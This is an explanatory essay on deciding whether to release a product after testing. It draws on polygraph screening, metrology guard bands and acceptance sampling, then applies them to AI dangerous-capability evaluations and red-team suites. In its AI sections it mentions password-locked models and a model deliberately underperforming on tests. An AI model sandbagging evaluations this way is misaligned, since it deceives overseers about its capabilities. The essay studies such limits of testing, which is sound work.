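A probability does not settle a decision. Let *q* be the probability that a product is hazardous once the test result is in, *C*_FA the cost of a false acceptance and *C*_FR the cost of a false rejection, each measured against the cost of deciding correctly. Releasing the product has an expected cost of *q* × *C*_FA, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*_FR. Holding it back is cheaper when the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to

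*q* > *C*_FR / (*C*_FA + *C*_FR).

If a false acceptance is 99 times as costly as a false rejection, the limit is 1 / (99 + 1), or 1%. Suppose the probability of a hazard before testing is 5% and the test has a specificity of 90%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the risk after a clean result is

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.16%.

That risk is above the limit, so the decider should hold the product back even though it passed. The decider would also hold it back if the test flagged it, so the test cannot change the decision and is not worth running for this purpose. Raising the sensitivity to 85% lowers the remaining risk to 0.87%, which is low enough for a clean result to justify release.

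The totals over many products confirm this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such products are hazardous, each false rejection costs one unit, and each hazardous release costs 99. Holding back all 1,000 products costs 950 units. Releasing those that pass the 80% test costs 1,085 units, because it lets through 10 hazardous products and wrongly holds back 95 harmless ones. With the 85% test, the total is about 838. Trusting the weaker test's clean results is therefore worse than holding back every product without testing.

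The break-even sensitivity is 82.7%. Better specificity hardly lowers it, since even a test with no false alarms would need a sensitivity of 80.8%. The probability before testing and the cost ratio affect it much more, as the next table shows for a specificity of 90%.

| Probability of hazard before testing | Sensitivity needed if false acceptance is 99 times as costly | Sensitivity needed if it is 999 times as costly |
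|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55.5% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Few validation studies could demonstrate the higher sensitivities. A test that catches all 30 known hazards could still have a sensitivity as low as 89%, which meets the requirement in the 5% row at the lower cost ratio but not in the 10% row. If a developer's testers catch only one of two hazardous models, as in the exercise with password-locked models, the developer cannot show that a clean result meets even the requirement in the 2% row.

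The cost rule also determines where to set the threshold on a scored test. A score should count as a flag when its likelihood ratio, multiplied by the odds before testing, exceeds *C*_FR / *C*_FA, so a rarer hazard requires stronger evidence. The Council reached the same conclusion for polygraphs. With costs held equal, a low base rate favours a "friendly" threshold, which flags fewer people, because nearly all the errors are false alarms. An agency that cares mainly about catching spies will want a "suspicious" threshold, which flags more.

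Both can be right, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example with 16 violators among about 1,616 flagged employees, removing everyone flagged makes sense only if leaving a violator in place does more than 100 times as much harm as removing an innocent employee. Investigating them instead reduces the harm from each false alarm. The Council added that rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than sidelining a trained employee, and that turning away a nuclear physicist does more harm than turning away a baggage screener.

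### When nobody knows the base rate

The Council acknowledged that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme, but it could set rough bounds. These were enough because the conclusion was the same anywhere within them. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the real number of serious threats across the security agencies were ten times the number reported in the press, the base rate would be well below 1%. Another appendix, National Academies Press' *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening*, suggests estimating the base rate by taking the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, adding estimates for unreported and uncaught spies, and dividing by the number of people who had access to secrets.

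A new kind of product has no such record. Its developer can count earlier products that turned out to be harmless, but if the new one is more capable than all of them, that count may be a poor guide to its risk. The "base rate" is then somebody's judgment about a single case, and qualified people can differ by a factor of five without either making a mistake. Two experts can agree on the costs, the 1% limit, and the test's 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and still reach opposite decisions after a clean result. An expert who put the probability of a hazard at 2% before the test would now put it at 0.34% and release the product, while one who started at 10% would now put it at 1.8% and hold the product back.

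It helps to report the break-even probability before testing, which is 5.7% here, because more argument about the test result will not resolve this disagreement. The experts can then discuss whether the probability was above or below 5.7%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number. Their uncertainty does not affect the decision if all their estimates fall on the same side. If the estimates fall on both sides, as 2% and 10% do, only a more sensitive test or better evidence about the product itself will help.

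The base rate also depends on what counts as the hazard. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's screening programme, 85 reacted significantly, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor lapses. Examiners appeared to count these as successes. The Council pointed out that if the programme was meant to detect serious breaches, all 85 were false alarms, assuming none was hiding something worse. If it was meant to detect any lapse, many people who passed were probably misses, since agency staff said almost everyone with a clearance had committed at least one.

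### When people disagree about the costs

The 99 to 1 ratio in the worked example is an assumption. For polygraph screening, the Council found no scientific basis for putting the main costs on a single scale. Reasonable people could disagree about how to weigh morale at the national laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy, or how much weight to give the unsettled possibility that the test treats ethnic groups differently. The National Academies Press appendix on decision analysis calls the cost of an undetected spy the hardest to estimate, because it ranges from almost nothing if the spy is incompetent to an enormous sum if the spy succeeds. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were caught on their first attempt.

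For these reasons, the main review advised against a quantitative cost-benefit analysis of polygraph policy. The appendix is somewhat more favourable, arguing that attempting one may still lead to better decisions than leaving the choice to specialists, who can become attached to old policies and trust their own methods too much. It also describes a more modest format, a table that lists each policy's financial cost, remaining spies, false accusations and security violations without converting them into a single unit. People can then disagree about the trade-offs while using the same estimates.

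People who refuse to name a cost ratio still choose one implicitly. Anyone who releases a product with a remaining risk of 1.16% is acting as if a false acceptance were less than about 86 times as bad as a false rejection. Working out the implied ratio is useful because people who cannot agree on a ratio may still agree that a particular one is absurd. The Council found little awareness among government agencies that setting a polygraph threshold involves such a choice. It also cited a 1981 experiment in which six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts from a mock crime on an eight-point scale of confidence in guilt. If all six had used the same cutoff on the scale, the share of innocent people flagged would have ranged from 27% to 76%. A rule that sets one nominal threshold therefore does not guarantee a consistent trade-off between errors if the people reading the results use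 the scale differently.

### What people do after a pass

The cost rule treats the cost of a false acceptance as fixed, but a pass can raise that cost if people respond by dropping other precautions. After talking with officials in several agencies, the Council concluded that many of them regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as cleared of suspicion. Once new employees passed, some agencies gave them the same access to classified material as other staff before their background checks were complete. The Council also heard suggestions that employees watched their colleagues less closely when all of them had taken the test. The evidence that people relaxed other precautions was testimony, and nobody had measured how much security was lost.

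Dropping other safeguards after a clean result could matter even if it made missed hazards only slightly more damaging. In the worked example, a clean result from the 85% test leaves a risk of 0.87%, which justifies release as long as a false acceptance is less than 114 times as harmful as a false rejection. If each missed hazard became 20% more damaging, that ratio would rise from 99 to about 119, and the same result would no longer justify release. At the friendly polygraph threshold, a pass reduces the probability that someone is a spy by about 23%, so the benefit would disappear if precautions lapsed afterwards and let each spy do 30% more damage. The Council advised agencies not to relax other security because of negative polygraph results.

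A test can also have benefits that its error rates do not capture. People who believe in the polygraph may confess or decide not to spy. In one experiment, 13 of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector admitted having received answers to a test in advance, compared with 1 of 20 questioned without the machine. This benefit would disappear if people stopped believing in the machine. It also does not make a pass more reliable, so it cannot justify trusting the people who passed.

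### Who makes the value judgment

The Council said that elected officials or their appointees should make this choice, with help from the science of decision making, because the choice depends on how much weight to give each kind of error. Scientists would estimate how many spies and innocent employees each policy would flag, and the officials would decide which result was acceptable.

The Council did not keep strictly to this division. It also concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, and that the Energy Department faced "an unacceptable choice" between too many false accusations and too many undetected threats. In the National Academies' news release on the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), committee chair Stephen Fienberg called the polygraph a "blunt instrument". Whether a choice is unacceptable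 depends on values as well as error rates. The Council could defend its conclusion on the grounds that it holds for a wide range of values, since a threshold strict enough to catch most spies flags hundreds of innocent people for each spy caught, and a lenient threshold misses most spies. But an official who put a very high value on deterrence could accept all of the Council's estimates and still keep the programme.

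The US government still uses the polygraph. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that current budget documents include a $31 million project to modernise it, with some of the money going to AI "scoring algorithms". The Pentagon's vetting agency says its active research does not use large language models or analysis of faces and voices. In July, an official said that the AI models then under development had been trained mainly on laboratory studies of volunteers. The Council had judged such studies a poor guide to accuracy in real screening.

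## Setting the pass mark to allow for measurement error

Choosing a threshold is easier when a test measures the same quantity that the rule limits. A polygraph score does not measure disloyalty, so an agency has to choose its threshold based on the shares of liars and truthful people who exceed it. A mercury reading is in the same unit as the legal limit, so an inspector can calculate how far below the limit a reading must be for the sample to pass.

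### From a reading to a probability

In OIML's guide, the tolerance limit, *T*, is the limit on the true value, and the acceptance limit, *A*, is the pass mark for the reading. For mercury in the waste water, *T* is 10 nanograms per litre.

The laboratory reports its best estimate, *y*, and a standard uncertainty, *u*, which describes how widely the true value might be spread around that estimate. Often a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation *u* describes the spread well. The probability that the sample conforms is the share of the curve on the permitted side of the limit:

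P(conforms) = Φ((*T* − *y*) / *u*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. If *u* is 0.5 nanograms per litre, a reading of 9.5 is one standard uncertainty below the limit, so the sample has an 84% chance of conforming.

For a minimum requirement, the subtraction is reversed, so the limit is subtracted from the estimate. In one of OIML's examples, a soft-drink container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals, and a test gives a bursting strength of 509.7 kilopascals with a standard uncertainty of 8.6. The estimate is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the minimum, which gives a 99% probability that the container met the requirement before the test destroyed it.

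### Simple acceptance

The simplest decision rule, which metrologists call simple acceptance or shared risk, sets the pass mark at the limit itself. If a sample reads exactly 10.0, half of the curve lies on each side of the limit, so either verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong. A more precise test narrows the range of doubtful readings but does not change the 50% chance of error for a reading exactly at the limit.

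The average error rate is much lower, because most products are not near the limit. OIML describes a factory whose ball bearings may wobble by no more than 2 micrometres. The wobble averages 1 micrometre, 4.2% of the bearings exceed the limit, and the factory's test has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. By OIML's formulas, under simple acceptance about 0.8% of all bearings produced would be faulty but shipped, and about 1.7% would be good but scrapped.

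A particular item can have a high risk of false acceptance even when the average risk is low. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for laboratories and the bodies that accredit them, warns that an instrument can pass under a rule with an average false-acceptance risk of 2% and still have close to a 50% chance of being out of tolerance. The average may be enough for someone buying thousands of bearings, but calculating it requires knowledge of the production process, which serves as the base rate. For a one-off product with no production history, some metrologists hold that a laboratory can report only the risk for that item.

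### Guard bands

To reduce false acceptances, an inspector can move the pass mark below the limit. The gap is the guard band:

*w* = *T* − *A*

A positive *w* gives guarded acceptance. To hold faulty shipments to 0.1% of production, the bearing factory needs a pass mark of about 1.7 micrometres, a guard band of about 0.3. The cost is that it now scraps good bearings amounting to 7.5% of production. It also rejects faulty ones amounting to about 4.1%, so nearly two-thirds of the rejected bearings are good. (OIML's commentary describes the 7.5% as a share of the bearings that fail inspection, but its formula gives a share of all bearings made.)

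In the 1998 and 2013 editions of ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts and measuring equipment, the default guard band was two standard uncertainties. A part measured exactly at the pass mark therefore had at most a 2.3% chance of not conforming. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), the third edition, replaced the fixed band with a default 95% probability of conformity. If the permitted range is much wider than the measurement uncertainty, this gives a band of 1.65 standard uncertainties and a 5% chance that a part measured at the pass mark does not conform.

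The change made the risk at the pass mark the same for every part. Under the old rule, the risk had varied from about 5% for parts with a very narrow permitted range to less than half that for parts with a wide one. According to the annex to the standard, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), the old band could raise production costs unnecessarily. The new default accepts a higher risk for most parts to reduce scrap.

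The table applies different guard bands to the mercury limit, again with a standard uncertainty of 0.5.

| Guard band | Pass mark (ng/L) | Chance that a sample reading exactly the pass mark is over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard uncertainties | 8.5 | 0.1% |
| 2 standard uncertainties (ISO default until 2017) | 9.0 | 2.3% |
| 1.65 standard uncertainties (current ISO default) | 9.2 | 5% |
| None (simple acceptance) | 10.0 | 50% |
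| −2 standard uncertainties | 11.0 | 97.7% |

The last row has a negative guard band, which puts the pass mark above the limit. OIML calls this guarded rejection and notes that people often use it when they want clear evidence of a breach before taking action. Its main example is a speeding ticket. The limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. That level of confidence requires a reading 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit:

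*v* = 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

A driver measured at 105 km/h is about 99% likely to have been speeding but gets no ticket.

### Who bears the doubt

If drivers instead had to prove, with the same 99.9% confidence, that they had kept to the limit, they would need a reading of about 94 km/h or less. A reading between 94 and 107 km/h proves neither speeding nor compliance, so the outcome depends on who has to prove their case.

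ISO's general principle is that uncertainty counts against whoever does the verifying. A supplier who wants to show that a part conforms must narrow the permitted range by the guard band, while a customer who wants to show that it does not must widen the range by a guard band. This gives both a reason to measure more precisely. It can also leave a reseller with a part that measures so close to the limit that they can't prove to the next customer that it conforms or to the supplier that it fails.

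An allowance for measurement error can favor sellers over the people a limit protects. According to Čop (2023), in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories*, European food inspectors checking for pesticide residues treat the legal limit as exceeded only when the reading minus two standard uncertainties is still above it. A sample just short of that mark counts as compliant even though it is about 97% likely to be over the limit. This protects sellers from false accusations but leaves consumers at risk of eating food that exceeds the limit.

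Whether this is too lenient depends partly on how the regulator chose the limit. Some limits already include an allowance for measurement error, and ILAC advises that these don't need a further guard band. An inspector who added one would allow for the same error twice.

A decision rule can also have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes one with four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional results cover readings within a guard band on either side of the limit. The customer then knows the result is doubtful, but someone still has to decide what to do with the product. An ISO standard on checking conformity, *Statistical methods*, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

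### Agreeing the rule before the test

The same reading can pass under one guard band and fail under another, so a "pass" means little unless the reader knows the decision rule. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, therefore governs how laboratories choose and report the rule. When a customer asks for a pass or fail verdict, the laboratory must clearly define the specification and the decision rule. It must also get the customer's agreement to the rule, unless the specification already contains one.

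The laboratory then has to document the rule, taking into account the risks of false acceptance and false rejection, and apply it. Its report must identify which results the verdict covers, which specification the item met or failed, and which rule the laboratory used. ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. Otherwise, either of them could choose the guard band that gives the verdict they want. (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over ILAC's work in January 2026, according to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026).)

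Under ILAC's guidance, the customer takes the risk of a wrong verdict because the customer specifies the rule. Čop adds that some customers do not know this risk exists, so the laboratory needs to understand what the measurement is for.

### Capping the uncertainty

A second way to control errors is to reject results from tests that are too imprecise. Under one rule that inspectors have used for measuring instruments, an instrument passes if its measured error is within the permitted error. The result counts only if the expanded uncertainty of the measurement (two standard uncertainties) is no more than one third of the permitted error. For meters that measure flowing liquids other than water, the limit is one fifth.

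The cap makes large violations unlikely to pass, although the chance of error at the limit is still 50%. Suppose an instrument's true error is one third larger than permitted. It has a 2.3% chance of passing if the expanded uncertainty is exactly at the one-third cap, but about a 25% chance if the expanded uncertainty is as large as the permitted error.

Without a cap on uncertainty, simple acceptance would let a supplier use a test of any quality. This may be why *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria are not a valid decision rule on their own. Guarded rejection needs a cap even more, because a wider uncertainty raises the pass mark, so a supplier benefits from using a poor test. The World Anti-Doping Agency sets one guard band for all laboratories, based on the largest uncertainty it allows, so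 an athlete gains nothing from being tested by a less precise laboratory.

Better measurement can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, whereas a guard band reduces one by increasing the other. In an OIML example with simple acceptance, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth lowers false acceptances from about 0.1% to 0.04% of production and false rejections from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether better equipment is worth its price depends on how much the avoided mistakes would have cost.

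Guard bands and caps both depend on an honest estimate of uncertainty. A supplier who understates the uncertainty gets a narrower guard band and a more lenient pass mark. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, observe that people often take the uncertainty in a calibration report as a sign of the laboratory's quality, which gives laboratories another reason to report a small uncertainty.

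### What an AI capability score lacks

OIML's method requires the product to have a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value. The tester must be able to describe the uncertainty in that value with a probability distribution or something close to it, and someone must have specified the permitted limit. The guide also assumes that the tester has corrected for every known, significant systematic error.

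Some AI tests can partly meet these conditions. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that a model is too dangerous to release if it can solve more than 50% of a large class of hacking problems, and they test it on 100 problems drawn at random from that class. At a true rate of 50%, the standard uncertainty of the score is 5 percentage points. If the developer has to show with about 95% confidence that the model is below the limit, the model is released only if it solves 41 or fewer problems. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the model is above the limit, it is held back only if it solves 59 or more. A model that solves between 42 and 58 would be held back under the first rule and released under the second.

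This guard band of about 9 points covers only the random error from drawing 100 problems. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, which can make a model score well below its real ability. In the exercise with password-locked models, further training would have raised one model's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, nearly four times the width of the band. Testers could add an allowance based on how much stronger elicitation has raised scores in the past, but they would have little reason to expect the next model to behave like earlier ones. A model that deliberately underperforms would make such an allowance even less reliable. A known error distribution is therefore the hardest of OIML's three conditions for an AI test to meet.

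The other two conditions are also doubtful. A success rate on a fixed set of problems can be measured, but it changes with the model's tools and token budget. The ability that matters for release, such as helping a novice make a weapon, may have no single true value. A developer can choose a number for the limit, but experts may disagree about whether harm becomes likely at that number. OIML's guard bands do not cover that doubt, because the guide treats the limit as a constant and keeps uncertainty about the consequences of exceeding it separate from measurement error.

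A developer that publishes a numerical margin for an AI test would therefore need to explain which errors the margin covers and how it estimated those errors. The phrase "far below expert level" leaves an unspecified amount of room for error. A developer can also be cautious without using a number, by treating a model as hazardous until tests rule the hazard out.

The rules for agreeing on a decision rule and reporting it can be followed without knowing the error distribution. Before testing, an AI developer could write down what score counts as a pass, whether uncertainty about a score counts for or against release, and what happens to a model that neither clearly passes nor clearly fails. But a laboratory's customer agrees to the rule and accepts the risk of a wrong verdict, while many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have no say in the developer's rule.

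## How much testing shows that a hazard is rare

A limit of 50% would be far too lenient for most severe hazards, where one success in a thousand attempts might matter. At such low rates, a test will often find nothing even if the hazard exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. This is true of what a model might do with better elicitation, but a test that finds nothing does put an upper bound on how often the hazard appears when people use the model as the testers did.

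### The bound after zero failures

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of revealing the hazard and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 1%, 100 trials will all be clean 37% of the time, so a clean set of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an all-clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

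(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
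|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

To claim with 95% confidence that a hazard occurs in fewer than 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 trials in which it never appears, because 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about ten times as many. If the hazard appears once, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim.

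"95% confidence" means that if the rate were 1% or more, the tester would get 299 clean trials at most 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the product before the test.

### Acceptance sampling

Factory inspectors have long had standard plans for this kind of problem. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) traces the international standard ISO 2859 to a US military standard of 1950, which was a compromise between Army and Navy schemes from the Second World War. A plan has a sample size, *n*, and an acceptance number, *c*. The inspector draws *n* items at random from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than *c* are faulty. Requiring 299 clean trials is a plan with *n* = 299 and *c* = 0.

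A plan's operating characteristic curve shows how likely the plan is to accept a lot at each possible share of faulty items. The table gives points on the curves of three plans, assuming large lots.

| True share faulty | *n* = 50, *c* = 0 | *n* = 125, *c* = 3 | *n* = 299, *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 96% | 5% |
| 3% | 22% | 48% | 0.01% |
| 7% | 2.7% | 2.2% | almost 0 |

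To read the two risks from a curve, someone must first decide which lots should pass and which should fail. European rules on measuring instruments use 1% faulty for a good lot and 7% for a bad one. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting the good lot, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting the bad one. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) reports that the plan with 50 items and no failures allowed has a producer's risk of 39.5%. The plan with 125 items and three failures allowed cuts that to about 4% and also slightly lowers the consumer's risk. A larger sample that tolerates a few failures can therefore be better for both the producer and the consumer than a smaller one that allows none.

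These are the ISO definitions of the two risks. JCGM 106, the guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology that contains the mercury example, reverses the conditional probability and uses the chance that a lot is bad, given what the inspector found in the sample. Göb and colleagues regard the definitions as complementary. An inspector can use the ISO risks to choose a plan before seeing any items, but needs the JCGM risks to judge the lot in hand.

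For a lot of 1,200 items in which 1% faulty is the worst tolerable quality, ISO's usual plan is to test 80 items and accept the lot if no more than two fail. A lot with two failures therefore passes, even though 2.5% of the sample was faulty and the lot is probably worse than tolerable. By the formulas of Göb and colleagues, the chance that it is worse is roughly 95% if the inspector knew nothing about the lot beforehand. The plan is lenient because it aims to avoid rejecting a steady supplier's good lots.

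How much a clean sample shows also depends on prior knowledge. Suppose an inspector tests 315 of the 1,200 items and finds no faults. With no prior information, the probability that the other 885 are also free of faults is only 26%. It rises to about 75% if 0.3% of the factory's past items were faulty on average and most lots were much better than that. When testing destroys the items, the buyer receives only the untested ones. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) finds that the consumer's risk under ISO's plans for isolated lots can then be high if few items remain.

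A new AI model is a single product, so the closest thing to a lot is the set of all attempts people will make with it.

### Claims that an AI capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this reasoning to AI evaluations. They define absence as a success rate below a chosen safety threshold, *p*₀, so a capability can count as absent even if the model occasionally succeeds. If a model succeeds in *k* of *n* independent trials, the exact test calculates how likely *k* or fewer successes would be at a true rate of *p*₀. A probability below 5% supports the claim that the rate is lower than *p*₀. With no successes, that probability is (1 − *p*₀)^*n*.

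A test's power is the chance that it will support the claim when the claim is true. The 299-trial test has little power for models just below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce a clean set only 22% of the time.

Testers can often save trials by checking results as they arrive. The usual method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, whose formulas appear in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). The tester keeps a running score of how much better a low rate explains the results so far than a high rate does, and stops when either rate explains them much better than the other. Suppose the high rate is the threshold, 5%, the low rate the tester wants to recognise is 1%, and each kind of error may occur 5% of the time. Each clean trial then adds 0.041 to the score, and each success by the model subtracts 1.61. The tester declares the capability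 absent at +2.94 and present at −2.94.

The tester can stop the sequential test after 72 trials if the model never succeeds, or after 112 if it succeeds once. A fixed-length test with the same error limits takes 181 trials and allows up to four successes. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the sequential test takes roughly 110 trials on average, about 40% fewer than the fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability.

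Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If the hazard occurs in 1% of trials, a tester who keeps rerunning the 299-trial test has about a 40% chance of getting a clean run within ten tries.

Testing many capabilities also creates more chances for error. If a developer tests for ten capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of claims, so each of ten claims must meet a 0.5% standard. At a 1% threshold, each capability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's method, which compares the smallest probability with 0.5%, the next smallest with 1%, and so on. Simes's test is less strict, but on its own it shows only that at least one capability is absent.

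A developer needs such a correction if it wants every statement in a list of absent capabilities to be right. The correction is unnecessary for limiting false acceptance when a model is released only after clean results on all ten tests, because a hazardous model would still have to pass the test for its own hazard by luck. The drawback of requiring ten clean results is false rejection. A model that shows each capability in 0.1% of trials has a 74% chance of passing each 299-trial test, but only about a 5% chance of passing all ten if the results are independent.

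Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities relied on evaluations too small to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The models may still have lacked those capabilities.

Kaur reached a similar conclusion about eight public test suites, mostly collections of prompts that try to make a model produce harmful answers. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. The largest suite had 2,100 items, fewer than the 2,995 needed to test for that rate, but seven of the eight were large enough to test for a rate of 1%. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them, so the results show what the suites could detect, not how safe any model is.

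A 95% bound also may not be enough to justify release when releasing an unsafe model would be much worse than delaying an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has half that, release requires 915 clean trials. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it requires 92,097.

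### When trials are not independent

These sample sizes are valid only if each trial provides new information. Asking a model the same question 299 times might show that it rarely answers that question harmfully, but gives little evidence about how it answers other questions. Paraphrases provide more information, but a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose a suite of 520 prompts consists of clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the suite is equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and a clean result no longer supports a claim that the rate is below 1%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*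 (2026), one set of 7,725 queries consists of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. That set would be equivalent to about 2,270 independent queries if the correlation were 0.1, and about 590 if it were 0.5. The correction is approximate, but ignoring positive correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

Developers do not always report enough for readers to make the correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

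A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. NIST's AI 800-3 guidance separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Running the whole benchmark can measure the first exactly, but the second is still uncertain. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when testers can draw conclusions about a whole family of tasks from some of them. In one setting they analyse, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ.

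Attackers make the problem harder because they learn from failure. Someone who tries a hundred prompts, changing each after seeing the last response, has not run a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, so a second trial would need another operator who knows nothing of the first. A skilled campaign can still be very informative. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If dangerous models fail on 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the 90% would require a model known to be dangerous.

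### From a test to billions of uses

Even independent, representative trials can miss hazards that will appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If a model responds harmfully once in 100,000 queries, a test of 2,995 queries has a 97% chance of producing no harmful responses. A million similar queries from users would produce about ten.

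Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures without observing them. A query that the model refuses may still produce a harmful answer if someone repeats it often enough. Using Claude models from 2024, the researchers estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each test query, fitted a trend to the ten highest values, and extrapolated to the worst query in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In their broader tests on the worst query, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method provides more information than counting failures, but it assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not adapt.

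Use after release can supply far more trials than any test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The lack of reports is informative only if a success would have become public, and Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

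### A biology trial with few successes

For some hazards, the important question is how much a model increases a person's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 of them could use language models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone on laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

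Four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If the models had truly doubled a 6.6% completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement. If the models have no effect, a trial would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they less than double the rate. With an easier task that 30% of the internet group could complete, about 60 people in each group would be enough, but success at that task might not predict success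 at the whole procedure.

To get more information from the same people, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would increase success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps. This suggests some benefit, but the interval includes no effect, and the researchers chose the combined analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one. The analysis gives some evidence against a threefold increase, but a regulator worried about a 50% increase could not rule one out.

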